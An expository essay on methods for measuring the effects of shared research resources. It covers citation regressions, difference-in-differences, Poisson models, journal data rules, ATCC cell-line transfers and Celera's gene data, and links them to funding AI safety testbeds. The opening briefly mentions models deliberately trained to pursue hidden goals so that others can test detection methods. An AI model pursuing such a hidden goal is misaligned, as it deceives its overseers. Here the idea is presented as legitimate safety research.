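# Natural Experiments on Shared Research Resources, and Whether Their Methods Can Measure What Enables AI Safety Research

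## Shared research resources and how their effects can be estimated

A shared research resource is a material, dataset, model, tool or facility that many researchers outside its maker's group can use. The standard example in biology is the cell line, a population of cells descended from one sample that keeps dividing in the laboratory. A public collection keeps frozen stocks and mails a vial to any laboratory that pays the fee. AI safety research, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended or to detect when they do not, also relies on shared resources. An alignment testbed is a shared environment, benchmark, dataset or deliberately flawed model on which researchers try out safety methods. For example, a group might train a language model to pursue a hidden goal and publish it so that others can test whether their detection methods find the goal. An open-weight model is one whose trained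 parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Researchers need the weights to study a model's internal workings or retrain it to misbehave, because they can do little of this through a chat window.

Shared research resources cost money to build and maintain, so funders need to know how much research they enable that would not have happened otherwise. Economists of science have mostly studied this question in biology, by looking for times when access to a resource changed for reasons that had little to do with its scientific promise. Their best-known cases are a set of cell lines that moved into a public collection, the gene data of the company Celera, and a change in the licence terms for engineered mice.

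### Use, counterfactuals and selection

Use of a shared resource is easy to count. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, examined the code repositories of papers accepted at five leading machine-learning and computer-vision conferences from 2021 to 2025 and recorded which earlier repositories each one acknowledged. The top 20 percent of acknowledged repositories received 81.5 percent of all acknowledgements. They conclude from the most acknowledged repositories that much recent empirical progress builds on large models with published weights.

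An acknowledgement in a paper shows only that somebody used a resource. The effect of the resource is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same research without the change in access. Suppose 500 papers use a testbed. Without it, perhaps 450 of those teams would have used the next best one or built a rough substitute in two weeks, and published much the same paper. The testbed then caused 50 papers, plus any improvement in the quality of the other 450. Some of the 50 may be displacement, meaning research that moved from another subject.

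Studies of shared data seldom make this comparison. In *The academic impact of Open Science*, Klebel and colleagues (2025) reviewed 67 studies of open data, 25 of which dealt with reuse, and found that most did not compare usage figures with a counterfactual. They reason that nobody can reuse data that nobody can get, so the baseline is zero. This is true for reuse of a particular dataset, but it doesn't help the funder, because a researcher without the dataset would have spent the year on other work.

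A second problem is that items do not enter resources at random. Curators accept the cell lines that people already ask for, and a laboratory that releases one model out of ten will probably choose one of the more interesting ones. The selection effect is the difference in outcomes that arises because better or worse items end up in a resource. The marginal effect is the change that the resource itself causes for an item of given quality, and it is what the funder pays for. Selection can also make a resource look less effective than it is. For example, a collection that rescues neglected items could do a great deal of good but look useless in a simple comparison.

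### Regressions with controls

Most of the evidence on sharing compares papers whose authors posted data or code with papers whose authors did not. The simplest comparisons don't adjust for other differences between the papers. For example, Hicsonmez and colleagues report that conference papers with official public code have, on average, more than twice the citations of papers without it, and they note that this is a correlation. Researchers usually improve on this with a regression that controls for whatever they could measure, such as age, field and number of authors. They then treat the remaining gap in citations between otherwise similar papers as the part associated with sharing.

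In *An Analysis of the Effects of Open Science Indicators on Citations*, Colavizza, Cadwallader and Hrynaszkiewicz (2026) linked 576,537 publications from 2020 to 2022 in the French government's Open Science Monitor to citation counts. They ran their main regression on the 337,928 publications with complete records. Their controls included the number of authors and references, publication date and type, language, field and open-access status. Data sharing was associated with 14.3 percent more citations, software sharing with 13.5 percent more and having a preprint with 19 percent more.

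These averages vary with the controls used and the field studied. The software figure is 6.5 percent in a simpler model without field, language and publication type, so adding those controls roughly doubled it. The data-sharing figure ranges from 34.9 percent in medical research to −1.4 percent in the humanities. Colavizza and colleagues also had no measure of the research's quality, its authors' reputation or the journal's standing, and they decline to call any of the results causal.

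Omitting a single control, such as a paper's age, can greatly distort an estimate. *Open Science in Astrophysics* (Joshi and Croft, 2026) analyzed 53,194 peer-reviewed papers published between January 2021 and April 2025. Papers that linked to code on GitHub had a median of 3 citations, against 5 for the rest, but they were also newer, with an average age of 1.8 years against 2.4. In this sample, each additional year was associated with about 45 percent more citations. After controlling for age and the other traits they measured, Joshi and Croft found that open code was associated with 16 percent more citations and open data with 32 percent more.

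The adjusted figures are clearly better than the raw ones, but adding one control reversed the sign, so the missing controls might also change the estimate. Joshi and Croft name journal prestige as the most likely of these, though they think it matters less for code and data than for open access, since few journals have systematic policies on sharing code or data. Authors' confidence in their results is harder to deal with. Confident authors may be more willing to post their data, and Joshi and Croft list this among the causal mechanisms because, they argue, readers take sharing as a sign of quality and cite accordingly. But the same pattern would appear if readers never noticed the data and simply cited sound papers more often. That would be selection, and the dataset has no variable that distinguishes it from an effect of sharing.

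Estimates of the citation advantage of sharing vary widely in other fields. Klebel and colleagues describe an early study of gene-expression data that put the advantage at 69 percent, and a later study of the same kind of data that put it at 9 percent after controlling for a range of confounders. *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports that average citation rates did not differ by the availability of either data or code. Some of this spread must be real, since a reusable gene dataset and a traffic survey are different kinds of resource. The rest is what one would expect when the most important variable is how promising the work was to begin with, which authors, editors and curators all act on but nobody records.

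### Difference-in-differences

A natural experiment is an event outside the researcher's control that changes access for some items and not others, for reasons unrelated to their promise. The change itself, in who can use a resource or at what cost, is an access shock. With such an event in hand, a researcher can stop comparing levels between unlike items and compare changes. Difference-in-differences takes the change over time in the affected group and subtracts the change in a comparison group. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call it arguably the most popular research design of its kind. The regression behind it is short:

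$$y_{it} = a_i + t_t + b\,(\text{treated}_i \times \text{post}_t) + e_{it}$$

- $y_{it}$ is the outcome for item $i$ in year $t$, for example the citations to one dataset in 2024.
- $a_i$ is a fixed effect for the item, a separate constant for each one. It absorbs everything about the item that stays the same over the years, including quality that nobody has measured.
- $t_t$ is a fixed effect for the year. It absorbs whatever hits all items alike, such as growth in the number of papers that could cite them.
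- $\text{treated}_i$ equals 1 for items whose access changed and 0 for the others; $\text{post}_t$ equals 1 in the years after the change. Their product is 1 only for affected items after the change.
- $b$ is the estimated effect of access.
- $e_{it}$ is everything left over.

The improvement over the regressions on French papers and astrophysics comes from $a_i$, the item's constant. A brilliant dataset may collect more citations than a mediocre one every year, but $a_i$ keeps that stable gap from biasing $b$. It does not account for changes in an item's popularity. If a dataset was about to become fashionable anyway, and its owners opened it because they saw this coming, $b$ will include the extra citations it would have received without being opened.

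To rule that out, the researcher has to assume parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed alike without the access shock. Nobody can check this directly, because it concerns events that did not happen. The closest available check is an event study, which replaces the single $b$ with a separate estimate for each year before and after the change, measured against a reference year, usually the last one before the change. Estimates near zero in the earlier years mean that the two groups had been moving together. If the estimates start to rise two years before access opens, that suggests researchers were already turning to the affected items. Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, add the standard warning that failing to find an earlier trend doesn't prove the assumption, and with few items and noisy counts a real trend is easy to miss.

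Items often open at different dates, and the plain regression then also uses items that opened early as a comparison for items that open later. If the effect on the early items is still growing, their growth gets subtracted from the later ones, and in bad cases $b$ comes out negative although every item gained. To measure how often this matters, Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, re-estimated 1,430 specifications from 116 economics papers with two newer methods that avoid the problem. The sign of the estimate changed in 14.9 percent of comparisons with one method and 12.0 percent with the other. Much of that is noise, since the sign changed and the two estimates also differed significantly in only 3.9 and 2.8 percent of comparisons. An older study that used the plain regression is probably not seriously affected, but it is still worth re-running with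 a newer method.

### Additive and proportional effects

Suppose the owners of a dataset open it to everyone, and a similar dataset stays closed. Yearly citations move as follows.

| | Before | After | Change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly shared item | 10 | 18 | +8 | 1.80 |
| Comparison item | 8 | 10 | +2 | 1.25 |

Subtracting the changes gives 8 − 2 = 6 citations a year, and the regression above gives the same estimate, $b = 6$. Dividing the ratios gives 1.80/1.25 = 1.44, an effect of 44 percent.

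The two answers rest on different counterfactuals. Under the additive one, the shared item would have gained 2 citations, like the comparison item, and reached 12. Under the proportional one, it would have grown by a quarter, like the comparison item, and reached 12.5, and its actual 18 is 44 percent above that. The disagreement is slight here because the two items started close together. If the comparison item had ten times as many citations, rising from 80 to 100, its ratio would still be 1.25 and the proportional effect would still be 44 percent. But the additive counterfactual would be 10 + 20 = 30, and the estimated effect of sharing would be a loss of 12 citations a year. The two methods give the same counterfactual when both items start at the same level, which is a good reason to choose comparison items with similar citation histories.

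Researchers usually cannot tell from the data which version to believe. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2020) proved that parallel trends holds under every order-preserving rescaling of the outcome, including logarithms, in essentially three situations: access was as good as random, the distribution of outcomes without the change would have stayed the same over time, or the first condition holds for one part of the population and the second for the rest. Citations grow over time, and people choose what to share, so a researcher normally has to argue for one scale. For citations, the argument tends to favour proportions, because when a literature grows by a quarter, a paper with 80 citations a year is likely to gain more than a paper with 8.

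The obvious way to estimate proportional effects is to take the logarithm of citations, but many items get no citations in a given year, and zero has no logarithm. A common workaround, used in both the French and the astrophysics studies, is to take log(1 + citations) and read the coefficient as a percentage. Chen and Roth show that this reading is wrong whenever sharing affects the chance of getting any citations, because the coefficient then depends on the units. In their most striking example, a study of bribes paid at customs in Mozambique, the coefficient is −3.7 with bribes in the local currency and −0.11 with the same bribes in thousands of dollars. Citations have a natural unit, which makes the problem harder to notice, but a paper's first citation still counts for slightly more on this scale than a rise from 10 to 20. At least a quarter of the publications in the French study had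 no citations, so its estimate of 14.3 percent is less reliable than it looks.

Count models avoid the dodge. Poisson regression, the commonest, keeps the right-hand side of the equation and makes it the exponent of the expected count:

$$E[y_{it}] = \exp\big(a_i + t_t + b\,(\text{treated}_i \times \text{post}_t)\big)$$

Poisson regression can use observed counts of zero, and $e^b$ is a rate ratio, the factor by which access multiplies the expected count. In the example, $b$ is about 0.365 and $e^b$ is 1.44. The counts need not follow a Poisson distribution. *Dealing with Logs and Zeros in Regression Models* (Benatia, Bellégo and Pape, 2022) explains that the estimate is consistent so long as the equation for the mean is correct. The paper also illustrates what the ratio measures. If one group goes from 100 to 110 and an equally large one goes from 10 to 12, the average of the individual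 gains is 15 percent, while the mean rises by 10.9 percent. Poisson regression estimates the rise in the mean. A funder who cares about total research should want that measure, though a few heavily cited items can dominate it.

In a model built on logarithms, rate ratios multiply, so the combined estimate for a paper with a preprint, shared data and shared software is 1.19 × 1.143 × 1.135, or about 54 percent more citations. Colavizza and colleagues instead add the three percentages and suggest, with caution, a figure of 46.8 percent.

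### Instruments

Some journals created a natural experiment on data sharing when they began to require authors to post their data, because an article published just after the new rule should, on average, be about as good as one published just before. Christensen, Dafoe and colleagues (2019), in *A study of the impact of data sharing on article citations*, matched 17 leading journals that had made the change to 13 that had not. As a further check, they collected theoretical articles from the same 17 journals, since a rule about data should not affect those.

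The rules made no detectable difference. Over the first five years after publication, the Poisson coefficient for empirical articles is −0.02 with a standard error of 0.06, which gives a rate ratio of 0.98 and a rough 95 percent interval from 0.87 to 1.10. The 32 percent increase from astrophysics is well outside that interval, and the 9 percent increase from gene-expression data is just inside it. But this estimate is for the effect of having a rule, so sharing itself could still matter if most authors ignored the rule.

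Christensen and colleagues estimated the effect of sharing data by using the journals' data-posting rule as an instrument, meaning a source of variation that affects access and influences the outcome only through access. They studied two journals known for relatively strict enforcement, the *American Economic Review* and the *American Journal of Political Science*, and compared each with a rival journal in its field. The share of articles with posted data rose from under a quarter before the rules to about 70 percent after. The method divides the rule's effect on citations by its effect on the share of articles with data. For illustration, if articles under the rule collect 45 more citations on average and the share with data is 45 percentage points higher, attributing the rule's whole effect to the extra datasets gives 45/0.45 = 100 citations each. The published estimate is 97 additional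 citations, with a standard error of 34.

An instrument has to meet two conditions. The first, relevance, is that the rule changes sharing, and the jump to 70 percent shows that it does. The second, the exclusion restriction, is that the rule affects citations only through sharing, which is harder to establish. For example, a strict rule might put off authors with confidential data and so change which articles a journal gets. Christensen and colleagues looked for shifts in the articles' methods, subjects and authors' institutions. Such tests can't go much further, because a shift in quality can't be observed directly.

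There are other reasons for caution. Their event study shows a trend in economics before the rule began, which they attribute partly to a single 2001 article with about a hundred times the citations of most others in the journal. Citations did not rise in either field in the first five years after publication; the advantage appears only in the totals up to November 2017. They find the delay reasonable, and it may be, because articles in these fields collect less than half of their 15-year citations in the first five years. But there are only two treated journals, and the estimate of 97 also includes the effects of anything else that happened to either journal around the date of its rule.

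## Selection and marginal effect: cell lines moved into a biological resource center

A journal that starts to require data may also start to attract different articles. Cell lines offer a simpler case, because the article that first described a line is usually in print before a public collection acquires the line, and the move can't change the article's quality. Furman and Stern (2011), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, used this to separate the selection effect from the marginal effect for 108 articles whose materials moved into a large American collection. The full estimates are in Furman and Stern (2010), the manuscript they revised after peer review. MIT News' account of the printed article, *How research goes viral*, reports the same sample, range of effects and split by journal.

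### What a biological resource center does

A biological resource center collects, tests, stores and distributes living research materials such as cell lines, microorganisms and DNA. The largest is the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC) in Virginia, founded in 1925. By 2009 it held more than a million items and sent out more than 250,000 a year.

Without such a center, a biologist has to request material from the laboratory that made it. Scudellari's *Sharing Made Easy* describes how Melina Fan, a doctoral student in Boston, asked 20 laboratories in 2004 for plasmids, pieces of DNA that each encode a gene. Perhaps half replied. Laboratories have good reasons to ignore such requests. Growing and posting a sample takes time, and the person asking may be a rival or planning an experiment that would show the original result to be wrong. Some laboratories want co-authorship in return.

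Even when a sample arrives, it may not match its label. HeLa cells, which came from Henrietta Lacks, a Baltimore woman who died of cervical cancer in 1951, grow so vigorously that a few stray ones can take over another culture. Walter Nelson-Rees and his collaborators showed that HeLa had contaminated dozens of the cell lines in wide use in the 1970s. A group that thought it was studying another tumor could spend years on cervical cancer cells and publish results that misled those who built on them. Each laboratory had little reason to pay for tests, since most of the benefit would go to others and a bad result would cast doubt on its own papers.

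The center addresses this problem by certifying its materials. ATCC tests the identity and viability of each one on arrival and periodically afterwards, and spreads the cost over all later users. It also offers independent access, meaning that any qualified researcher can order a material on standard terms without the approval of the laboratory that made it. The center also preserves materials that nobody wants yet. *Thermus aquaticus*, a bacterium from the hot springs of Yellowstone, had no practical use when ATCC took it in. Kary Mullis used its heat-resistant enzyme more than 15 years after the bacterium's discovery to develop the polymerase chain reaction, the standard way to copy DNA, and won a Nobel Prize for the method. Because of economies of scale, a center with a million items can pay for equipment and specialists that a single laboratory can't. Small collections depend on a few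 people and often close when those people leave. The first draft of Furman and Stern (2002) mentions three university collections that were looking for a new home early that year; two were defunct by July.

### Three collections that had to move

The materials in a center tend to come from articles that would have been widely cited anyway. Zyontz and Thompson, in *Addgene depositors get more citations*, give an extreme example from Addgene, a plasmid repository. Feng Zhang's 2013 article on CRISPR gene editing gathered nearly 2,400 citations in four years, and Addgene filled over 6,500 requests for its plasmids. Deposit may well have added citations, but it is unlikely to explain most of them. Part of the 2002 draft has the same problem. Furman and Stern drew 190 ATCC deposits at random and acknowledged that they could not use this sample to separate an article's own value from what deposit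 added.

They therefore looked for deposits that did not depend on how promising the material was, and found three collections that had each moved to ATCC as a whole.

| Collection | Earlier home | Reason for the move | Start of deposits | Linked articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumor Immunology Bank | Salk Institute | Funding pressure at the institute | 1982 | 72 |
| Human Tumor Bank | Sloan-Kettering | Institution-wide funding limits | 1981 | 30 |
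| Gazdar Collection | National Cancer Institute | Adi Gazdar took a job in Texas | 1994 | 6 |

The 2002 draft also included a fourth collection, of single-celled organisms, whose move Ellen Simon had paid for with a private endowment. The later sample leaves it out, which makes sense because a donor who pays to move a particular collection probably has views about its value.

ATCC's catalog lists the article that first described or used each material, and Furman and Stern counted that article's citations in each year from publication to 2001. They matched each of the 108 articles to a control, the most similar article in the same journal and year according to an algorithm that compares titles, abstracts and subject headings. When no article was similar enough, they used the article printed just before the one being matched. The data contain 4,857 observations, one for each article in each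 year.

In the description in their data archive, *Replication data for: Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants* (2011), the most-related controls are instead those with the closest citations before the move. The manuscript's account is more likely to be right. Over the whole period, the moved articles averaged 11.1 citations a year and the controls 3.5. The estimates below show a large gap even before deposit, which close matching on earlier citations would have removed.

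The date of deposit is also inexact. News of a transfer spread before the official date, and some materials took 24 months to clear ATCC's procedures. Furman and Stern therefore set aside a three-year transfer window, from the year before the official date to the year after. Their main estimate compares the years before this window with the years after it.

### Two equations and two effects

The first equation has one constant for each matched pair of articles:

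$$E[y_{it}] = \exp\big(a_j + t_t + g_{t-p} + s\,\text{moved}_i + w\,(\text{moved}_i \times \text{window}_{it}) + b\,(\text{moved}_i \times \text{post}_{it})\big)$$

As before, $y_{it}$ stands for yearly citations and $t_t$ for the calendar-year effect. The other terms are new:

- $a_j$ is a fixed effect for pair $j$, shared by the moved article and its control.
- $g_{t-p}$ is a fixed effect for the article's age, where $p$ is its year of publication.
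- $\text{moved}_i$ equals 1 for an article whose material eventually went to ATCC, in every year, including the years before the move. Its coefficient $s$ is the selection effect.
- $\text{window}_{it}$ equals 1 during the three-year transfer window, and $\text{post}_{it}$ equals 1 in the years after it. The coefficient $b$ is the marginal effect.

This equation lets the moved articles be better than their controls, but by the same factor $e^s$ in every pair. The second equation drops that restriction by giving each article its own constant:

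$$E[y_{it}] = \exp\big(a_i + t_t + g_{t-p} + w\,(\text{moved}_i \times \text{window}_{it}) + b\,(\text{moved}_i \times \text{post}_{it})\big)$$

The second equation has no selection term because $\text{moved}_i$ never changes for a given article, so $a_i$ absorbs it. This gives a more credible estimate of $b$ but none of $s$. Furman and Stern fitted both equations as negative binomial regressions, which resemble Poisson regression but allow counts to vary more widely, and report that Poisson versions gave consistent findings.

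With pair effects, the rate ratio for selection is 2.12, so the moved articles had about 112 percent more citations than their controls before ATCC was involved. The rate ratio is 1.42 for the transfer window and 1.71 for the years after it. Applied to a control article with 4 citations a year, holding age and calendar year constant, these ratios give the following.

| | Calculation | Citations a year |
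|---|---|---|
| Control article | | 4.0 |
| Moved article before the window | 4 × 2.12 | 8.5 |
| Moved article in the window | 8.5 × 1.42 | 12.1 |
| Moved article after the window | 8.5 × 1.71 | 14.5 |

A funder who compared the two articles only after the move would find a gap of 10.5 citations a year and might credit all of it to the collection. In this example, the collection caused about 6 of those citations, and the other 4.5 would have occurred without it.

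Furman and Stern point out that the 112 percent figure describes this sample, not ATCC's deposits in general. Curators at the Salk Institute and Sloan-Kettering, rather than ATCC, had picked these materials one by one years earlier. An article that introduces a usable cell line may in any case collect more citations than other articles on the same subject.

### The size of the marginal effect

With article effects the estimated gain rises to 125 percent. The other main specifications give smaller numbers.

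| Specification | Gain after deposit | Rough 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair effects | 71% | 15% to 155% |
| Article effects | 125% | 64% to 208% |
| Article effects and a separate age trend for moved articles | 68% | just above 0% to 180% |
| Moved articles only, years in five-year groups | 63% | 7% to 149% |
| Moved articles only, smooth curve for years | 58% | 7% to 132% |

The intervals above are reconstructed from Furman and Stern's standard errors, on the assumption that those errors apply to the rate ratios. Furman and Stern print them beside the logarithmic coefficients, but they agree with the significance levels in the same tables only as errors of the rate ratios.

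Their summary of the results gives a range of 57 to 135 percent. The lower figure is from the last row of the table. The upper figure matches none of the manuscript's estimates of the overall effect, the highest of which is 125 percent, so it may be left over from an earlier version. The estimates did change between versions. The 2002 draft reported a gain of 81 percent with article effects, and Furman and Stern's 2007 slides, *A Penny for your Quotes?*, reported a selection effect of 108 percent and a marginal effect of 91 percent with pair effects. Differences of this size are unsurprising given the wide intervals and the changes in the sample. For a funder, a range of roughly 50 to 100 percent is a better summary than any single figure.

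The last two rows of the table use only the 108 moved articles, so badly chosen controls cannot bias them. These articles were different ages when their materials arrived at ATCC. If two articles appeared in 1974 and 1979 and both materials moved in 1982, one article was eight years old at deposit and the other was three, which helps separate a jump after deposit from the normal effect of age. But nearly all the deposits fell within a few years of each other, so a full set of calendar-year effects would have absorbed most of the variation. Furman and Stern therefore had to group the years or fit a curve through them.

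These estimates are probably also the most exposed to the problem with staggered dates, because the regression can compare the moved articles only with each other. This may be one reason the last two estimates are the lowest. The main regressions are less exposed because they include 108 control articles whose materials never moved.

### Slower ageing

In the event study, citations to moved articles rose from about 40 percent above the expected level in the years just after the transfer window to over 125 percent above it by ten years after deposit. Furman and Stern attribute the growth partly to preservation. A cell line in a maintained freezer stays usable, while most research is useful to others for only a few years.

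The average article whose material moved to ATCC was published in 1979, about four years before the deposit. Since the transfer window excludes the year before deposit, the average article has only about three years of citation history before the comparison begins. Citations to articles in the sample peaked three or four years after publication and then declined. The estimated gain therefore mostly reflects citations that declined more slowly than those of the control articles, rather than citations that were flat and then jumped.

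The choice of scale matters more than usual here because the moved articles started at about twice the citation level of their controls. Suppose a control falls from 4 citations a year to 2, while a moved article falls from 8.5 to 7. On a proportional scale, the moved article should also have fallen by half, to 4.25, so 7 is a gain of 65 percent. On an additive scale, it should have lost 2 citations and fallen to 6.5, so 7 is a gain of 8 percent. A proportional scale is easier to defend for citations, but here it also gives the larger estimate.

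The other explanation is that articles about cell lines age slowly wherever the cells are kept. Researchers may go on citing them for as long as they use the line, while newer findings soon supersede an article that reports a finding. To test this, Furman and Stern estimated a separate age trend for the moved articles. The trend was 2.8 percent a year, not significantly different from zero, and the estimated effect of deposit fell from 125 to 68 percent. They then tried to separate this trend from one that starts only at deposit, but could not do so with their data.

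It is hard to know how much to deduct. The 68 percent figure is better if cell-line articles naturally last longer, but too low if the collection makes them last, because the added trend then removes part of the effect the study set out to measure. Articles whose cell lines stayed in the laboratories that made them would be a better comparison, since they would age like articles whose cell lines were moved, except for the collection's influence.

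### Whether the timing was unrelated to promise

The stated reasons for the moves suit a natural experiment, because neither an institute-wide budget shortfall nor a scientist's new job depends on whether a particular tumor line is about to become popular. The event study partly supports this. It shows no clear upward trend over the nine years before the transfer window, and Furman and Stern couldn't reject the hypothesis that all the pre-window effects were equal. They did see a small rise two and three years before the window, but it was noisy and depended on the estimation method. The estimates for the more distant years come from the minority of articles that were already old when their materials moved, so they can't rule out much.

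Someone still had to decide that these collections were worth saving. Two of the three university collections that needed a new home in the 2002 draft did not find one, and those that ATCC takes in are presumably better. Article effects remove any stable advantage, so this selection makes the estimate too high only if the people who saved the collections correctly predicted growth.

Funding pressure also complicates the counterfactual. A collection that is running out of money may answer letters slowly and let stocks deteriorate before it moves, in which case some of the later gain would be a return to normal service. The event study shows no dip before the transfer, which is mildly reassuring. But the collections probably could not have carried on as before. For a funder choosing between rescue and closure, the relevant comparison is with materials that become unobtainable, and a rescue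 might be worth more than any of these estimates.

The small number of separate events is the more serious weakness. Of the 108 articles, 102 belong to two collections that moved within about a year of each other, and both consisted of materials for cancer research. Anything else that made such materials more useful from the early 1980s on would look like an effect of ATCC. For example, research on HIV grew quickly after 1983 and needed human immune cells that would grow in the laboratory. The controls account for growth in the surrounding subject but can't account for extra demand for the cells themselves.

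Furman and Stern report that their findings hold when they leave out any one of the three collections, so no single collection produces the result. But without the Salk collection, most of the remaining articles belong to one that moved at almost the same time, so this check does little to rule out events that affected both. The true uncertainty is also larger than the intervals in the table suggest, because the standard errors allow for correlation within an article or a pair but not across a whole collection. The Gazdar Collection, which moved in 1994, is the only independent check on timing, and its six articles provide little evidence.

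### Certification or access

Other researchers could already obtain the materials in all three collections before the move, and no patents or formal transfer agreements restricted them. The transfers replaced a small specialist supplier with a large one that tested its stock, listed it alongside the relevant article in a widely read catalog, and had no stake in anyone's results. These changes all happened on the same date, so the regressions estimate only their combined effect.

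To find out which part mattered, Furman and Stern compared gains across different kinds of article. Materials from articles in leading journals gained 71 percent and those from other journals 116 percent. They read this as evidence for certification, because leading journals have already checked their articles thoroughly and an independent test of the material adds more elsewhere. But the difference is barely significant at the 10 percent level, and it could also arise because a catalog entry does more for an article few people had noticed. The prestige of the author's university should also signal quality, yet it made no difference, with gains of 79 percent for the top 50 universities and 87 percent for the rest.

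They also sorted the moved articles into quarters by citations before deposit, adjusted for timing. The gains, from the least cited quarter to the most cited, were 81, 143, 101 and 49 percent. They suggest that centers shouldn't restrict themselves to materials that are already famous. The advice is sensible, though part of the pattern is probably regression to the mean. Some articles are in the top quarter because they had a few lucky years, and their citations will tend to fall back whether or not their cells are moved.

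After deposit, citations from papers that the citation database assigns to several subjects rose by 154 percent, while citations from papers in a single subject fell by 27 percent, a decline that is only weakly significant. Furman and Stern argue that research spanning several fields benefits most from certification because it is more complex and has more to lose from a misidentified cell line. Easier access explains the pattern at least as well. A tumor immunologist could get the cells from Salk by asking a colleague, but a researcher in another field might not have known whom to ask. If testing were the main benefit, specialists should have gained too, since HeLa cells contaminated their cultures as readily as anyone else's.

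The number of institutions citing an article for the first time rose by 98 percent, and the number of new countries by 91 percent. Total citations rose by about as much, so the new users weren't especially far-flung, but the gain didn't come from the same few laboratories citing the article more often.

To isolate the effect of certification, a researcher would need a case where testing changed but access did not. According to the 2002 draft, ATCC regularly issues notices about cell lines it has found to be misclassified. Researchers can often still obtain such a line after the notice, so the fall in its citations, compared with similar lines that passed, would indicate how much they rely on the test. The difference between access and certification matters to anyone who might move alignment testbeds into a maintained library, because checking that files work as described costs more than hosting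 them.

### The comparison with ordinary grants

Furman and Stern ended with a rough calculation of whether a funder gets more citations by paying for a new project or by placing existing materials in a center. For new research they used a published estimate of $2,400 per citation at a top-ten biology department, or $2,887 in 2002 dollars. For a deposit they used $10,000, the top of the range in an OECD survey. They applied the 68 percent gain from the specification with a separate age trend to the citations an article collects over five years.

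| Type of article | Citations in five years | Extra citations from deposit | Cost per extra citation | Advantage over grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology department outside the top ten | 14.3 | 9.7 | $1,033 | 2.8 times |
| Top-ten biology department | 24.6 | 16.7 | $600 | 4.8 times |
| Article in the moved collections | about 60 | 41.0 | $244 | 11.8 times |

The comparison dates from the 2002 draft, which put the advantage at nearly threefold. The 2007 slides gave a range of 3 to 10. According to MIT News, the rough calculation in the printed article has centers lowering the cost per citation by a factor of 10. That factor applies to materials like those already in these collections. A funder who wants to extend deposit to ordinary university research should expect something closer to the first row.

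Several inputs were chosen to favor grants, including the high cost of deposit and the low cost of a citation from research. The main bias toward deposits is that the calculation counts only citations, so it gives no value to the new article a grant produces, while a deposit only increases the use of an article that an earlier grant paid for. The calculation also omits what users pay for the materials they order, which averages $223 per material in this sample.

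The result for ordinary articles has little margin for error. At $2,887 per citation, a deposit has to generate about 3.5 extra citations to match a grant, a gain of 24 percent for the article in the first row. The estimate of 68 percent is well above that, but its interval extends almost to zero. The calculation also applies the full 68 percent to an article's first five years, although the event study shows a gain of only about 40 percent soon after deposit. At 40 percent, the advantage for the ordinary article falls from 2.8 times to about 1.7. Citations after the fifth year would raise it again, possibly by a good deal, since the effect of deposit seems to grow with time.

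## Restricted access and ownership: Celera's gene data and gene patents

When cell lines moved into the American Type Culture Collection, testing, cataloguing and access all changed at once, so the estimates can't separate their effects. The effect of access is easier to study with gene data, because a DNA sequence is text and every copy is as good as the original. Gene data can also be "closed" in two senses. They may be hard to obtain because the holder charges for them or forbids users to pass them on, or they may be free to read but owned by someone who can demand a licence from users. AI models offered only through a paid interface are closed in the first sense.

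Between 2001 and 2003, the company Celera used contracts to restrict access to the sequences of 1,682 human genes. In the same decade, companies claimed thousands of human genes in patent applications that anyone could read. Celera's restrictions appear to have noticeably reduced research on its genes, while the patents probably had a small effect.

### Celera's contract

Sequencing a gene means working out the order of the chemical letters in its DNA. The Human Genome Project, a public consortium, began in 1990 and planned to sequence the whole human genome by 2005. From 1996, its laboratories had to post new sequences on an open website within 24 hours. In 1998, the scientist Craig Venter launched Celera, which aimed to sequence the genome in three years, and the public project moved its deadline up to 2003. Both published incomplete drafts in February 2001. Celera stopped sequencing after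 its draft, but the public project continued and by 2003 had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft.

In the meantime, Celera controlled the data on genes that the public project had not yet reached. *Intellectual property rights and innovation* (Williams 2012) describes the terms. Anyone who agreed not to redistribute the data or use them commercially could view them on Celera's website or order a free DVD. Academic scientists could use them for free in non-commercial research and publish the results. Celera also sold access, reportedly charging each pharmaceutical company $5 million to $15 million a year and each university laboratory $7,500 to $15,000. Anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. The buyers knew that the data would be free by 2003 but, in Venter's words, "didn't want to wait for it".

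The restrictions on a gene ended when the public project sequenced it again and posted the result, which happened in 2002 or 2003, depending on the gene. Williams classed 1,682 of the 27,882 known human genes as Celera genes, meaning Celera had been the first to sequence all of each gene's known transcripts, the RNA copies that cells use to make proteins.

### Celera genes compared with other genes

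To measure research on each gene, Williams used Online Mendelian Inheritance in Man (OMIM), a catalogue of links between genes and observable traits such as diseases. OMIM cites the papers behind each entry and grades how certain the link is. Williams used a directory of laboratories to identify which genes had a diagnostic test available. The simplest comparison is between the 1,682 Celera genes and 2,851 other genes sequenced in 2001.

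| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes | Other genes | Gap after controls, as a share of the average for all genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications since 2001 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 12–15% |
| At least a tentative link to a trait | 40.1% | 56.3% | 28–35% |
| A well-established link | 4.6% | 7.3% | 17–21% |
| A diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% | 22–23% |

Selection explains part of the raw gap. One branch of the public project first targeted genes of known medical value, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, so Celera was less likely to get to those first. Chance played a large part in which other genes Celera got to first, because both Celera and the main branch of the public project used shotgun sequencing, which breaks DNA into random pieces and reassembles them.

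To check for selection, Williams tried to predict which genes were Celera's from the number of papers published on each gene in every year from 1970 to 2000. If the sorting had been random, these counts should not have helped. They did help when all genes were included, with a p-value below 0.001, which means chance alone would produce a relationship this strong less than once in a thousand times. Restricting the comparison to genes sequenced in 2001 removes many of the targeted genes, but the p-value is still 0.033.

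The last column of the table gives the gap that remains after Williams controlled for earlier papers and, in one version, for the gene's location on the chromosomes. For publications, the controls cut the gap from 0.88 to 0.33 or 0.26, depending on the version. These controls are only a rough measure of a gene's promise, and they remove more than half of the gap, so a better measure might well remove more.

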